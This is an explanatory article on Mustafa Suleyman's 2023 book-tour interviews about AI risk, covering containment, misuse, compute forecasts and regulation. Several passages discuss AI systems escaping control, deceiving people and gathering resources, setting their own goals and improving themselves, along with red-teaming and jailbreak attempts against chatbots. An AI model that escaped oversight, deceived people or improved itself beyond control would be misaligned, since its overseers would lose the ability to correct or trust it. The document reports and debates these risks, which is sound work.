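# Mustafa Suleyman's 2023 book-tour interviews on AI risk

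## The book, the speaker and the interviews of 2023

Between August and October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a British entrepreneur and co-founder of the artificial intelligence company DeepMind, gave more than a dozen interviews about the dangers of AI. He was promoting *The Coming Wave*, a book he had written with Michael Bhaskar, which came out in the first week of September. He was also promoting a chatbot from Inflection AI, the start-up he now ran as chief executive. Inflection was assembling one of the world's largest supercomputers, and the more persistent interviewers asked how he reconciled that with his warnings.

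### From DeepMind to Inflection

Suleyman, who was 39, came to AI from social and policy work rather than engineering. He dropped out of Oxford to help start the Muslim Youth Helpline, a telephone counselling service, and worked on human rights policy with the Mayor of London, according to Rob Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on global problems. He also co-founded Reos Partners, a conflict-resolution firm. His biography for *Artificial Intelligence and the Containment Problem*, a late-October episode of the Hidden Forces podcast, lists the United Nations and the Dutch government among his clients there. This background shows in the interviews, where he talks far more about institutions and incentives than about algorithms.

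Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 with his childhood friend Demis Hassabis and the researcher Shane Legg. Google bought the company in 2014, and he became DeepMind's head of applied AI, with teams that worked on reading mammograms and eye scans and on cooling Google's data centres. He put much of his energy into securing outside oversight, mostly without success. He told 80,000 Hours that the founders had made an ethics and safety board a condition of the sale, and that they later tried to spin DeepMind out as a "global interest company" with a legal duty to consider everyone its work affected. While they were trying, Google set up an external ethics board. Campaigners objected to one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her past remarks about gay and transgender people, and by his account the board collapsed within a week. Google's parent company,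 Alphabet, then became too nervous to go ahead with the spin-out. In the interviews, Suleyman looked to governments rather than company boards for oversight, perhaps because of this history.

Suleyman left DeepMind in 2019 for a policy role at Google, moved the next year to work on Google's still unreleased chatbot, and quit in 2022 to found Inflection with LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Karén Simonyan. Inflection's product was Pi, short for "personal intelligence", a chatbot for conversation, advice and emotional support. Like ChatGPT, it ran on a large language model, a program that learns from huge quantities of text to predict the next word, but it did not write code, and Inflection did not let other companies build on the model. In 2023 the company had about 40 staff and had raised more than a billion dollars. It was running 6,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the standard hardware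 for training large models, and Suleyman expected 22,000 by December. He became chief executive of Microsoft AI in 2024.

### The state of things that autumn

OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the technology that made the book topical was less than a year old. In *AI is becoming more dangerous*, the machine transcript of his conversation with Steven Bartlett on the podcast The Diary of a CEO, Suleyman expressed relief that after a decade of raising the alarm he could call AI risk "a shared problem now". In May 2023 he had signed a one-sentence public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, an interview from launch week, reported that he had visited the White House twice since May.

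In July seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Inflection, made a set of pledges at the White House that became known as the voluntary commitments. Wiblin counted eight pledges. They included testing models for security flaws with both staff and outsiders, guarding against hackers and disloyal insiders, and making it easy for third parties to report vulnerabilities. The pledges were not enforceable. Suleyman acknowledged this on a panel in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Series on Emerging Technology, U.S. Foreign Policy, and World Order*. He said that some of the pledges covered things the companies already did, such as "red teaming", in which testers attack a model to find out how it misbehaves, and that the whole arrangement amounted to self-reporting. He had heard that the pledges might be included in an executive order within a couple of months. President Biden signed an order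 on AI on 30 October. Two days later, after most of Suleyman's tour had taken place, the British government opened its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

### What the book argues

Suleyman and Bhaskar argue from the history of technology that once an invention proves useful, it gets cheaper and easier to operate, more people get hold of it, and hardly anyone manages to reverse the process. They expect AI and synthetic biology (the design and manufacture of DNA) to follow this path. Suleyman told Bartlett that the cost of sequencing a genome had fallen a millionfold in about twenty years. The commercial rewards are enormous, since these tools could provide cheap energy, better medicine and more food, so companies and governments will race to build them. But the tools would also let a small group do damage that once took an army. This threatens the nation-state, because citizens pay taxes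 and leave violence to the state on the understanding that it can protect them. If the state fails to protect them, it loses its claim on them, but if it protects them by watching everybody, it becomes oppressive. Intelligence Squared's *Are We Prepared for the AI Revolution?* (2023), the summary of a stage event in London, describes the way out as a narrow path between too much openness and too much control.

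Two chapter titles framed many of the conversations. The first chapter is "Containment Is Not Possible", and the thirteenth, near the end, is "Containment Must Be Possible". The first title is Suleyman's judgment of history so far. "The whole historical drift of technology is that it has never been contained," he said in Roland Berger's *AI and society*, a later interview. That is too strong, and he had already conceded exceptions to Bartlett. Governments banned ozone-destroying CFCs, blinding lasers, and chemical and biological weapons. He explained that cheap or equally good alternatives usually existed in those cases, which he did not expect for AI.

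The later title is a demand. In *AI is becoming more dangerous*, Bartlett told Suleyman he could not see how anyone so clear about the incentives could believe in containment. Suleyman replied, "I didn't say it is possible. I said it must be." Asked why, he said the alternative was to side with transhumanists and treat the rise of such machines as the inevitable evolution of humans. About ten minutes later he said that people must make containment their first priority "because otherwise it contains us". Both remarks give reasons to want containment but no reason to expect it. Suleyman acknowledged this gap, saying he had written the book as an invitation to prove him wrong. His forecasts varied during the conversation, though. Early on, Bartlett asked whether people would work out how to stop the harmful uses, and Suleyman said he thought they would. An hour later, he put the odds as low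 that governments would learn from the pandemic how to handle other dangerous technologies.

### The vocabulary

Suleyman extended the older term "dual-use", which officials apply to goods with both civilian and military purposes, to "omni-use". An omni-use technology has one core that serves almost any purpose. His example was image recognition. A system that finds tumours in chest X-rays relies on the same technology as one that finds a target for an air strike. A ban on the targeting system would be hard to write without also covering the medical one, and the value of the medical system pays for the development of both.

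That commercial value drives what he called proliferation, the spread of a capability to more and more people as it gets cheaper and smaller. His example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in the summer of 2020 with 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. He told 80,000 Hours that by 2023 developers were getting similar abilities from models with 1.5 or 2 billion parameters, which would make them roughly 90 to 115 times smaller. He told Bartlett they were 60 or 70 times smaller. The saving comes mostly in running the model, since he said the computing needed to train one had not fallen hugely.

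Proliferation goes furthest with what the interviews call open-source models, whose weights (the trained parameters) anyone can download and run. The usual example was Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023. Some prefer the stricter term "open-weight", because a company can publish the weights under a restrictive licence and withhold the training data. The weights are what matter for the argument about risk, because a developer cannot recall them after release.

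Axios pointed out that Americans knew the word "containment" as the name of their Cold War policy towards the Soviet Union. Suleyman replied that he did not see technology as that kind of adversary but did want a plan on the same time scale. He used the word to mean keeping powerful technologies under human control by limiting who can use them and how, through engineering and company practice as well as law and treaties. His model of success was passenger aircraft, which are extremely safe under strict licensing and did not have to be abolished.

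### Pessimism aversion

Suleyman thought people avoided all this because of "pessimism aversion", his name for the habit of looking away from frightening conclusions about technology. In *AI is becoming more dangerous* he includes himself among those who feel the fear at first, and says people usually then recoil and decide either that nothing is happening or that everything will turn out well. They tell each other that new technology has always created new jobs. He thought the habit was worst "in elite circles" and came less from a need for optimism than from a dread of seeming pessimistic. People in Silicon Valley had called him a "decel", short for decelerationist, an insult he said he had to look up. When interviewers asked whether he was an optimist or a pessimist, he refused to choose, because he thought both attitudes distort judgement.

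The observation is probably fair to the technology industry of the 2010s, but people's aversion to a frightening conclusion doesn't make it true. Somebody who has studied the risks and found them small also has no good reply to being accused of avoiding the subject. Suleyman himself told Axios that he saw no real harm in AI at that stage. The aversion was not universal by then, as he readily said. Axios cited a survey of 213 AI experts in which only 19% were confident that humans would stay in control.

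### The appearances and their transcripts

The interviews began before the book went on sale. On 16 August, Foreign Affairs published *The AI Power Paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023), an essay on how states and companies might govern AI together. Ian Bremmer is a political scientist who runs the consultancy Eurasia Group. He and Suleyman discussed the essay on television the same day in PBS's *Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman on the Race to Regulate AI* (2023). Suleyman was also a guest on WIRED's podcast Have a Nice Future in August, and the Financial Times ran an interview with him on 1 September.

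Most of the rest were podcasts and stage events. The writer Sam Harris's *Can We Contain Artificial Intelligence?* (2023) covered the widest range of topics. Goldsmith and Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* (2023) is an episode of the national-security podcast Lawfare in which the Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith interviews Suleyman. The Diary Of CEO's *Google DeepMind Co-founder* (2023) was the longest of the podcasts with a known running time, at an hour and 47 minutes. In London, Suleyman debated the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who is much gloomier about AI. Harari's *Mustafa Suleyman & Yuval Noah Harari* (2023) is the full film of the debate. Center for Humane Technology's *Mustafa Suleyman Says We Need to Contain AI* (2023) is an episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention. In October, Suleyman spoke to business leaders at The Economic Club of New York (2023).

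| Date (2023) | Appearance | Host | Audience | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | WIRED, Have a Nice Future | Gideon Lichfield and Lauren Goode | Technology readers | An early stop, before publication |
| 16 August | PBS | Walter Isaacson | Television viewers | The case for states and companies governing AI jointly |
| 28 August | Harris | Sam Harris | Podcast listeners | Labour disruption, regulatory capture, superintelligence as a distraction |
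| 1 September | 80,000 Hours | Rob Wiblin | Listeners already versed in AI risk | Close questioning on timelines, open source and Inflection's own part in the race |
| 1 September | Financial Times | Newspaper interview | Business readers | Chip sales as a lever for AI standards |
| 4 September | The Diary Of A CEO | Steven Bartlett | General public | The long argument over whether containment can work |
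| 5 September | Goldsmith and Suleyman | Jack Goldsmith | Lawyers and security specialists | Dangers to individuals and to the state |
| 6 September | Axios | News interview | Political and business readers | Licensing, and aircraft as a model |
| 11 September | Harari debate for The Economist | Zanny Minton Beddoes | 857,229 views in one count of the YouTube film | A direct opponent |
| September | Intelligence Squared | Zanny Minton Beddoes | Theatre audience, then podcast | The choice between openness and surveillance |
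| 27 or 28 September | Council on Foreign Relations | Michael Froman | Guests in the room and about 350 online | China and export controls, with Bremmer and Helen Toner |
| 28 September | Center for Humane Technology | Your Undivided Attention | Critics of the technology industry | Saying no to some forms of progress |
| 12 October | The Economic Club of New York | Marie-Josée Kravis | Business leaders | A late stop, with an official transcript |
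| 23 October (recorded) | Hidden Forces | Demetri Kofinas | Podcast listeners | What success and failure might look like |

The date of the Council panel comes from the talk itself, in which Bremmer described Meta's AI announcements and a joke by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about having achieved human-level AI as the previous day's news. Those date from 26 and 27 September. According to his Hidden Forces biography, Suleyman sat on the board of The Economist, whose editor-in-chief chaired two of these events. He also appeared on the paper's science podcast, in *Mustafa Suleyman on the coming age of AI*.

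Only some of the interviews have public transcripts. 80,000 Hours has a full one by a staff member, Katy Moore, which makes it the safest source for his exact words. The Council and the Economic Club published transcripts of their own events, and The Economist has one of the Harari debate. Hidden Forces keeps its transcript for subscribers. The published summaries of the Harris and Lawfare interviews list subjects and sometimes hint at his view, but readers need the recordings to confirm what he said.

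The Diary of a CEO conversation needs the most care because software produced the transcript. *AI is becoming more dangerous* has "the ODs are low" where Suleyman said the odds were low, and it attributes to him a line of narration that introduces him as a billionaire. Those errors are easy to spot, but a sentence about self-improving AI, about 38 minutes in, is too garbled to rely on.

The episode's editing causes more problems than the software does. In the opening trailer, Bartlett asks what happens if we fail, and Suleyman begins to give "the really painful answer to that question". In the full conversation, he says those words in reply to a question about whether countries will cooperate. The episode's title at release also included the words "AI Could Release A Deadly Virus". In Suleyman's scenario, people experimenting with engineered pathogens release the virus, by accident or on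 purpose, and AI is one of their tools.

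## Why he feared misuse by people sooner than AI out of control

Suleyman distinguished harm done by people using AI, or misuse, from harm done by AI systems that set their own goals and act without human oversight, which he called autonomy. He expected serious misuse within a few years and thought dangerous autonomy was about a decade away. Much of what he said on the tour, including his defence of his own company, depends on misuse coming first.

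Suleyman distinguished misuse from AI out of control most clearly in his interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. Wiblin noted that Suleyman thought an AI might run a profitable online business within two years, yet saw no need to slow AI research for another ten. Suleyman replied that a person would still have to register the company and manage the bank account. He said a model that helps people with bad intentions is a different problem from a model with some "inherent property" that makes it dangerous by itself. He saw no sign yet of the second kind, but named two capabilities that could bring it sooner. One was autonomy by default, where engineers design a model to choose its own goals and learn to use any tool. The other was recursive self-improvement, where a model updates its own code or retrains itself.

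### Small groups with the power of states

Suleyman began his argument about misuse with social media. In the 1990s only a publisher could reach millions of readers, and the authorities could hold a publisher to account. Twitter and Instagram gave the same reach to anybody. He expected AI to spread the power to act in the same way. A model that could operate software, persuade people and direct other AIs would give one person the capacity of an organisation, or even of a state. He was thinking of models "two or three or maybe four orders of magnitude" beyond those of 2023, or 100 to 10,000 times larger, which he thought were not far away.

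Engineered pathogens were his darkest example. He told Steven Bartlett in *AI is becoming more dangerous* that the best tools would be able to create new pandemic pathogens "in a few years time". He told Wiblin that a much weaker model could already help by coaching a novice on where to get equipment and what to try when an experiment fails. He admitted that much of this knowledge was already on the web, so the relevant measure is the risk a model adds. He thought the risk added by Llama 2, Meta's downloadable model, was immaterial.

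This argument also covers accidental pandemics. Suleyman said the possibility that Covid-19 came from a laboratory should have been enough to end research that makes viruses more transmissible. He also mentioned an escape of foot-and-mouth disease in Britain in the 1990s. He may have had the wrong decade, since the well-known escape, from the Pirbright laboratories in Surrey, happened in 2007.

Bartlett suggested that a child in Russia might one day download something incredibly harmful in his bedroom. Suleyman thought this would be possible within five years, that is, by September 2028. He reasoned that free models trail the most advanced ones by two or three years, and he expected that gap to last.

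He had less to say about online attacks and disinformation. The summary of his conversation with Harris lists a "misinformation apocalypse" and "asymmetric threats", in which a weak attacker does great damage to a strong opponent. But when Bartlett described a caller who had cloned a relative's voice to ask for money, Suleyman was fairly calm. He said people had learned to recognise email scams, banks could add more independent checks, and AI already flagged suspicious card payments. This seems reasonable for fraud, because people can learn to distrust a phone call, but a habit like that wouldn't protect them from a new virus.

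The argument is strong because it assumes little about machines. Some people already want to do harm, and the argument requires only that AI make them more capable. It is weakest on practical biology, where someone with good instructions may still fail in the lab. Suleyman tried to answer that objection with his coaching example, but he offered no experiment to show how much a coach helps.

### Superintelligence as a distraction

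Suleyman called the obsession with superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, a "seismic distraction" from the debate. He said many of the officials he had met over the years had barely heard of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. But they did know the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up the whole world to make them. Officials decided the subject was speculative and not for them. National security staff listened when he talked about hostile groups and threats to the state, so he advised campaigners to talk about misuse.

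Wiblin pointed out that the past year's progress had made the idea sound less crazy. Suleyman agreed, and said the talk had been premature even in 2020. At the end of the hour, Wiblin asked whether people should already be working on AI with goals of its own, since it might be a problem in ten years and the problem is hard. Suleyman apologised for seeming to trivialise it. He said he had been talking about "the tactics of talking about these things publicly", and added, "We need 10x more people focused on misalignment." Misalignment means an AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend.

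The clarification covers only part of what he had said. Earlier in the same interview he had told Wiblin he was not in the camp that expects a model to escape, deceive people and gather resources just because it is capable. He called that idea anthropomorphic and "a distraction", which is a view about AI itself rather than about how to address a minister. He seems to have thought both that the escape story was wrong for the models of 2023 and that far too few people were preparing for later ones.

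Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has since given Suleyman some support on tactics. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) complains that some of the least sensible voices on AI risk used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and made a backlash inevitable. But he also thinks the world is considerably closer to real danger than it was in 2023. If so, officials who learned to think only about misuse now need to consider loss of control too.

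### His timelines for existential risk

Suleyman gave several answers about when AI might threaten humanity as a whole, three of them in the same conversation.

| Horizon | What he said | Interview |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 years | People closest to the work can see a place where "it could get out of control" | *AI is becoming more dangerous* |
| 10 years | He gives "a nontrivial percentage to some kind of existential threat" | 80,000 Hours |
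| 10 to 20 years | "I don't see that kind of existential harm" | *AI is becoming more dangerous* |
| To 2050 | AI "really does feel like a new species" that people must bring under control | *AI is becoming more dangerous* |

Some of the conflict is only apparent. He made the remark about five to ten years just after discussing pathogens, so "it" may mean the technology in anyone's hands. A person can also expect no catastrophe and still put the chance of one at a few per cent. And he didn't mean "ten years" precisely. He told Wiblin that he thinks of time as short, medium or very far out, and that ten years stood for medium. He recalled a 2011 conference in Oxford where the guests wrote down their dates for AGI. The dates varied hugely, and he thought people were still very bad at such estimates.

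The two middle rows are harder to reconcile. Suleyman told Wiblin that the risk over one decade was serious enough to count, but he told Bartlett that he saw no such harm for perhaps two decades, and that this made him "way less afraid". He never said what percentage he had in mind. He probably thought a catastrophe before 2033 was unlikely but possible, and was mainly afraid of what might happen in about thirty years. The "new species" of 2050 fits that reading.

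Bartlett doubted that he was much more intelligent than his French bulldog, and asked why a new species whose intelligence had no upper limit would want anything to do with him. Suleyman said that would depend on the goal its designers gave it. When Bartlett pressed him, he fell back on precaution, saying that people shouldn't build an AI if they can't be confident it will respect them. He also pointed out that human players adapt, and mentioned a person who had recently beaten a top program at the board game Go with a newly discovered strategy. A person had won this way, but another computer program had found the weakness first.

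### Harari and the machine that decides

The historian Yuval Noah Harari disagreed with Suleyman at a more basic level. Their London debate opened with the near future. According to the English subtitles on VoiceTube, the chair reminded Suleyman that he thought human-level ability across a range of tasks was plausible within three to five years, and asked him to describe 2028. One of the main points in getAbstract's summary is that people have now built a machine that can make its own decisions, which no earlier invention could do. Harari has long made this point, and at Davos in 2026 he was still arguing that AI is an agent and not just a tool, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*.

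The point matters because misuse requires a person to use the technology. A printing press or a bomb does nothing until somebody decides what to do with it. If AI makes some of the decisions, it can cause harm even if nobody intends it and the AI hasn't rebelled. A viewer's comment under The Economist's film of the debate, *Mustafa Suleyman & Yuval Noah Harari* (2023), picks out a good example. Harari recalled the complex debt securities behind the 2008 financial crisis, which an educated elite designed, putting millions of others at risk. AI could produce financial products that hardly anyone understands.

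Suleyman's division has no obvious place for that case, in which well-meaning people hand over decisions they can no longer check. Yet his view was closer to Harari's than the staging implied. Bartlett read him a line from Suleyman's book that calls AI more autonomous than any earlier technology. Suleyman and Harari have since talked again, in The Humanist Review's *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026), which Microsoft publishes. One of its questions is whether far greater intelligence will make the world harder to understand.

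### The compute figures

Suleyman's sense of urgency came largely from the growth in computation used to train AI models. He told Bartlett that DeepMind's 2013 Atari-playing program took two petaflops to train, and that Inflection's largest model in 2023 took 10 billion. He was using "petaflop" to mean a total of a million billion calculations, though engineers also use the word for a speed. He described the trend as tenfold growth every year for ten years, which is close to the rate of about 9.3-fold a year that his two figures give.

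But his starting point makes the growth look faster than it was. The Atari program was a small experiment even for its time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, estimates that it took about 470 petaflops to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. Inflection's model, eleven years later, used about 21 million times as much, which works out to growth of 4.6 times a year. In 2024 Epoch estimated that training compute for the leading models had been growing four to five times a year.

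This affects his main forecast. He told Wiblin that developers would be training models 1,000 times larger within three years, which matches tenfold annual growth. Four- to fivefold growth would give 64 to 125 times. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, a very large model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, was about 24 times its estimate for GPT-4. Companies now disclose too little for outsiders to measure the newest models, but he was very probably wrong, because reaching 1,000 times by the end of the forecast period in September 2026 would have taken another fortyfold increase in fourteen months.

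He also expected Inflection itself to train a model 100 times larger than the leading ones within 18 months, and he invited listeners to check this from his chip numbers. An H100 can do about a million billion calculations a second, and training runs commonly achieve around 40% of that. At that rate, the 22,000 chips he expected would have reached his figure of 10 billion petaflops in about 13 days. Running them all continuously for 18 months would have produced about 40 times as much computation. A less precise number format could have doubled the speed, bringing the total to about 80 times, still short of 100.

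His other forecast was that for at least five years, no single training run would cost $10 billion. He couldn't see how anyone would spend that much in six months. Doing so would take more than a million H100s, at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

But the two forecasts conflict. He told Bartlett that the leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and told Wiblin that each new generation of chips gives two to three times more computing per dollar. If a leading model cost only $100 million, and two generations of chips arrived within three years, each tripling the computing per dollar, a model with 1,000 times the compute would still cost about $11 billion.

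The cost forecast has done better than the size forecast. Epoch estimated that Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train, and found in 2024 that such costs had been growing by a factor of 2.4 each year. If that trend continues, the first $10 billion training run will come around the end of 2028, shortly after his five-year forecast period ends.

### Building what he warned about

Almost every serious interviewer asked Suleyman why he was building the technology he warned about. WIRED's hosts raised the question in August, and Bartlett asked, "Why did you do that?" Wiblin quoted the book's call for "buying time, slowing down" and contrasted it with Inflection's supercomputer.

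Suleyman didn't think training a larger chatbot was dangerous in itself, because the result would still be a chatbot. He saw the spread of power to many people as the main threat to the state, and Inflection did not let others build on its model. He conceded that power in a few hands was "equally bad" in a different way, since it can lead to authoritarian rule. He also said that larger models had proved easier to steer, although people had called GPT-3 hopelessly toxic.

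He then argued that abstaining would change nothing, because the commercial and geopolitical incentives were so strong that others would build the models anyway. That may well be true of a company with 40 staff. But days later he told Bartlett that when countries reason that a rival will build a dangerous technology if they don't, they create a "self fulfilling prophecy", and "that can't be right". He did not explain why this objection wouldn't also apply to companies.

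His third answer was that people learn safety by building, and that those who stay away from the newest models will always be a couple of years behind. Being a builder had also brought him into discussions at the White House. As evidence, he said that none of the known tricks for making chatbots break their rules worked on Pi, Inflection's chatbot. His answer is somewhat convincing, since nobody can test a safeguard on a model they don't have. It would be more convincing if Inflection had shared what it learned, but he told Wiblin that the company had published results on its models' general ability and nothing on alignment, the work of making them behave as intended. When Bartlett asked how much of his time he spent on containment, he said "basically all", because he counted building the product as part of it.

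Finally, he pointed to Inflection's structure and product. The company was a public benefit corporation, with a legal duty to weigh its effects on other people against profit. He called this an incremental step, which is about right, because in Delaware, where such companies usually incorporate, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty. He also said that Inflection was not working on autonomy or self-improvement. "We're not an AGI company," he told Wiblin, adding that it was not trying to build a superintelligence.

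### What became of these answers

Inflection kept its structure after March 2024, when Microsoft hired Suleyman, his co-founder Karén Simonyan and most of the staff. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, largely for a licence to its models. The legal duty stayed with Inflection and did not pass to Microsoft, which is an ordinary company.

In November 2025 Microsoft announced a superintelligence team under his leadership. In an interview that month, transcribed in The Singju Post's *The Next 10 Years Will Change Humanity Forever* (2025), he calls a superintelligence that improves itself and sets its own goals "the anti-goal". Microsoft's would be a "humanist superintelligence" that works for people. He thus kept the two limits he had given Wiblin but no longer said he was not building a superintelligence. A December 2025 briefing from Movistar Plus+ (2025) cites an industry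 watcher who thought the approach might clash with Microsoft's need to justify its spending on AI.

His limit on autonomy had also become looser. In the same interview he said that everyone would have a team of AI agents doing more and more tasks, "arguably" autonomously, though with a limited scope and asking permission for important steps. This is compatible with the strict definition he gave Wiblin, under which an autonomous system designs its own goals. But such agents would do much more than a chatbot for conversation and emotional support, and the training run he had called harmless was harmless because it produced only a chatbot. In 2023 Wiblin had told him that many people were working on agents, and asked what would delay useful ones for another ten years. By late 2026 agents could already finish many software jobs that take a skilled person a day.

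His timelines have also shortened. In 2023 he used the image of a new species when speaking of 2050, but in December 2026 he expected models to exceed human performance by 2028 at the latest, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*. Euronews' *AI could create a 'silicon species' that rivals humans, Microsoft chief warns* (2026) reports an essay in which he criticises Anthropic for treating AI like an ethical human, because this risks creating technology that nobody can control. Microsoft, his employer, wants AI to spread. Compton (2026), in *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*, reports that its CEO, Satya Nadella, called for both human control and broader access.

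Self-improvement is the harder test of what Suleyman said on the tour, because he told Wiblin in 2023 that progress on it would bring the danger nearer. He also promised to step back from self-improvement and autonomy when the time came, saying "then I will". At the leading companies, AI now writes most of the code and does a growing share of the research, although people still direct much of the work. Abhijith M B (2026) reports in *Really, really nervous* that Suleyman called AI improving AI a dangerous capability while Microsoft raced to the frontier and put agents into Windows 11.

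## What he meant by containment and which rules he asked for

Suleyman had promised to step back from dangerous capabilities when the time came, but this would achieve little unless other developers stopped too. He wanted containment to make sure they did. In *AI is becoming more dangerous*, he told Steven Bartlett that containment means to "close down, slow down, control" both the spread of AI and the use of the largest models, which could range from slowing them to banning them. Bartlett doubted that governments would manage any of this and kept returning to the question for over an hour.

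### What he told Bartlett

About 19 minutes into the interview, Suleyman predicted that people would stop the harmful uses of AI. "I do think we will," he said. He argued that nation states still hold the power to tax and to use force, and that regulation is a real tool. But he added that this would require states to update themselves quickly.

At 34 minutes, Bartlett asked him to imagine them both thirty years older and say whether containment had succeeded worldwide. Suleyman said it had to, and that he couldn't think otherwise. At 46 minutes, he said, "It must be possible." Bartlett suggested that he merely wanted it to be, and Suleyman said he desperately did.

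Suleyman offered some evidence that containment was possible. When Bartlett compared AI to a Rottweiler a thousand times his own size, Suleyman replied that people had contained Rottweilers, tigers, nuclear weapons and pandemic pathogens. Half an hour later he withdrew the last example, saying that Covid-19 proved people could not solve the containment problem in biology.

His remark about low odds comes from that later passage. Bartlett had asked whether every incentive worked against containment until a tragedy forced action. Suleyman said people shouldn't wait for one, and complained that governments had not learned even from the pandemic. Bartlett asked whether they ever would, and Suleyman said the odds were low. He gave no odds for containing AI itself, but the two are closely linked, because containing AI before a disaster requires governments to learn from a warning. Twelve minutes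 earlier, he had said that countries had only ever made extreme compromises after a catastrophe or under the threat of mutual destruction.

He insisted only after all this, at 87 minutes, that he had said "must be" and not "is possible". That wasn't quite accurate, since he had earlier said he thought containment would happen. He seems to have moved from a hopeful forecast to a demand under questioning.

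Suleyman meant "containment must be possible" as a demand, though it can also be read as a conclusion from evidence. A demand can go unmet, but it can't turn out to be false as a forecast can. Demanding containment also doesn't make it possible. Suleyman and Bhaskar (2025) argue in *FROM THE PAGE*, an extract from the book, that the need for containment grows as a technology becomes more powerful. That is a reason to try harder, but it doesn't show that containment is possible.

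A demand for containment can still improve the odds if enough people act on it and Suleyman's proposals are workable. He told Bartlett that wider public attention gave him hope. Paul Taylor, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books in 2024, found it hard to see how anyone would make progress on the proposals, because they need government, the technology industry and wider society to act together.

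### Three legal duties

Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked which of the White House commitments should become compulsory. Suleyman named three duties: to submit to audits of model size, to keep models from helping people make weapons, and to keep them out of elections.

The amount of computation used to train a model is a crude measure of its danger, but authorities can check it because large training runs need many chips. President Biden's order of October 2023 made companies report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Suleyman's figure for the largest model Inflection was running when he proposed the audits was 10 billion petaflops, or 10²⁵ operations, which is almost exactly the European threshold and a tenth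 of the American one.

He wanted a legal framework for harmful capabilities, covering biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and ordinary bombs. He thought a model should not make it easier for people without specialist knowledge to build them. He also thought such capabilities were "pretty easy to document". That is probably too optimistic, because it is much harder to show that no wording of a question would ever produce a dangerous answer than to show that a model has given one.

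The ban on electioneering was the most unusual of the three. Suleyman thought people shouldn't be able to ask Inflection's chatbot, Pi, how it would vote, or even how two candidates differ. He accepted that voters would lose some useful and accurate information, and said that avoiding harm always means giving up some benefits. Critics had called him naive, because anyone could already use free models for campaigning. He replied that large providers could still forbid this use in their terms of service, which would make it a little harder and perhaps a little taboo.

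Wiblin recalled that Twitter had made things easier for itself by banning election advertising. Three days before the episode came out, the company, by then called X, announced that American candidates and parties could advertise again. In February 2024 Inflection and 19 other companies pledged to act against deceptive AI content in that year's elections, but the pledge did not restrict campaigns from using chatbots for other purposes.

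### Licensing and the aircraft comparison

Suleyman told Axios that governments should license powerful AI systems, as they do aircraft. Developers would have to show that a system is safe before using it, instead of answering for the harm afterwards. This is the precautionary principle, and he told Bartlett that no technology had ever started out under it. He was wrong, though the exceptions help his case. American law has required drug companies to show that new medicines are safe before selling them since 1938, and in 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some gene-splicing experiments until they had worked out safety rules. Taylor's review has an example from AI. The researcher Geoffrey Hinton once predicted that AI would replace radiologists in reading medical images within five years, and Taylor thinks he was wrong partly because he underestimated how hard it is to bring products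 to a highly regulated market.

Aircraft are a harder model to copy than medicines. On the Council on Foreign Relations panel with Bremmer and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, Suleyman said that people don't need to understand how a system works as long as it behaves the same way every time. He said some aircraft components fail only once in ten million uses. Toner replied that the techniques engineers use to make sure an autopilot behaves as expected don't work on deep learning systems, which consist of billions of numbers that nobody can meaningfully inspect.

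Testing alone would be a slow substitute. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in ten million uses, a tester needs about 30 million trials without a failure. Even then, the result holds only if real use resembles the trials, and people who want a chatbot to misbehave look for questions the testers didn't try.

Toner also argued that governments should start with the agencies they have, with the Federal Aviation Administration handling AI in aircraft and the Food and Drug Administration handling it in medical devices. Lawmakers could then look for gaps, rather than expect one bill or one agency to deal with everything. Suleyman said he strongly agreed. His agreement is consistent with licensing if the licence covers only those gaps. He had just named two, autonomy and self-improvement, which he said no existing law covered.

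Suleyman thought developers shouldn't pursue autonomy at all. When Bartlett asked about self-driving cars, he made an exception for them because engineers can watch a car repeat the same manoeuvres many times. An autonomous weapon faces a new enemy every time, and he opposed giving such weapons lethal force. A ban would require a definition of autonomous weapons, and he told the panel that the United Nations had been trying to agree on one for almost twenty years, though it was closer to ten. Governments agreed only in November 2026 to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, and they haven't decided whether the rules will be binding.

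The United States has since moved indirectly towards licensing. Suleyman had suggested to Axios that the thinking behind export controls on China could also be used to limit who develops the most powerful AI at home. In June 2026 a presidential order set out a voluntary scheme that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly ruled out a licence. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. But the system has no published standard that a manufacturer can design for, which is what makes aircraft licensing work.

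### Chips and the nuclear comparison

Suleyman's main example of successful international control was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and he said about three had given them up in response to threats and rewards. (The usual count is four, since South Africa dismantled its own weapons and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan returned Soviet warheads to Russia.) Bartlett objected that uranium is expensive and hard to store. Suleyman agreed that nobody can download uranium, and said containment meant letting as few people as possible have access to the most dangerous AI.

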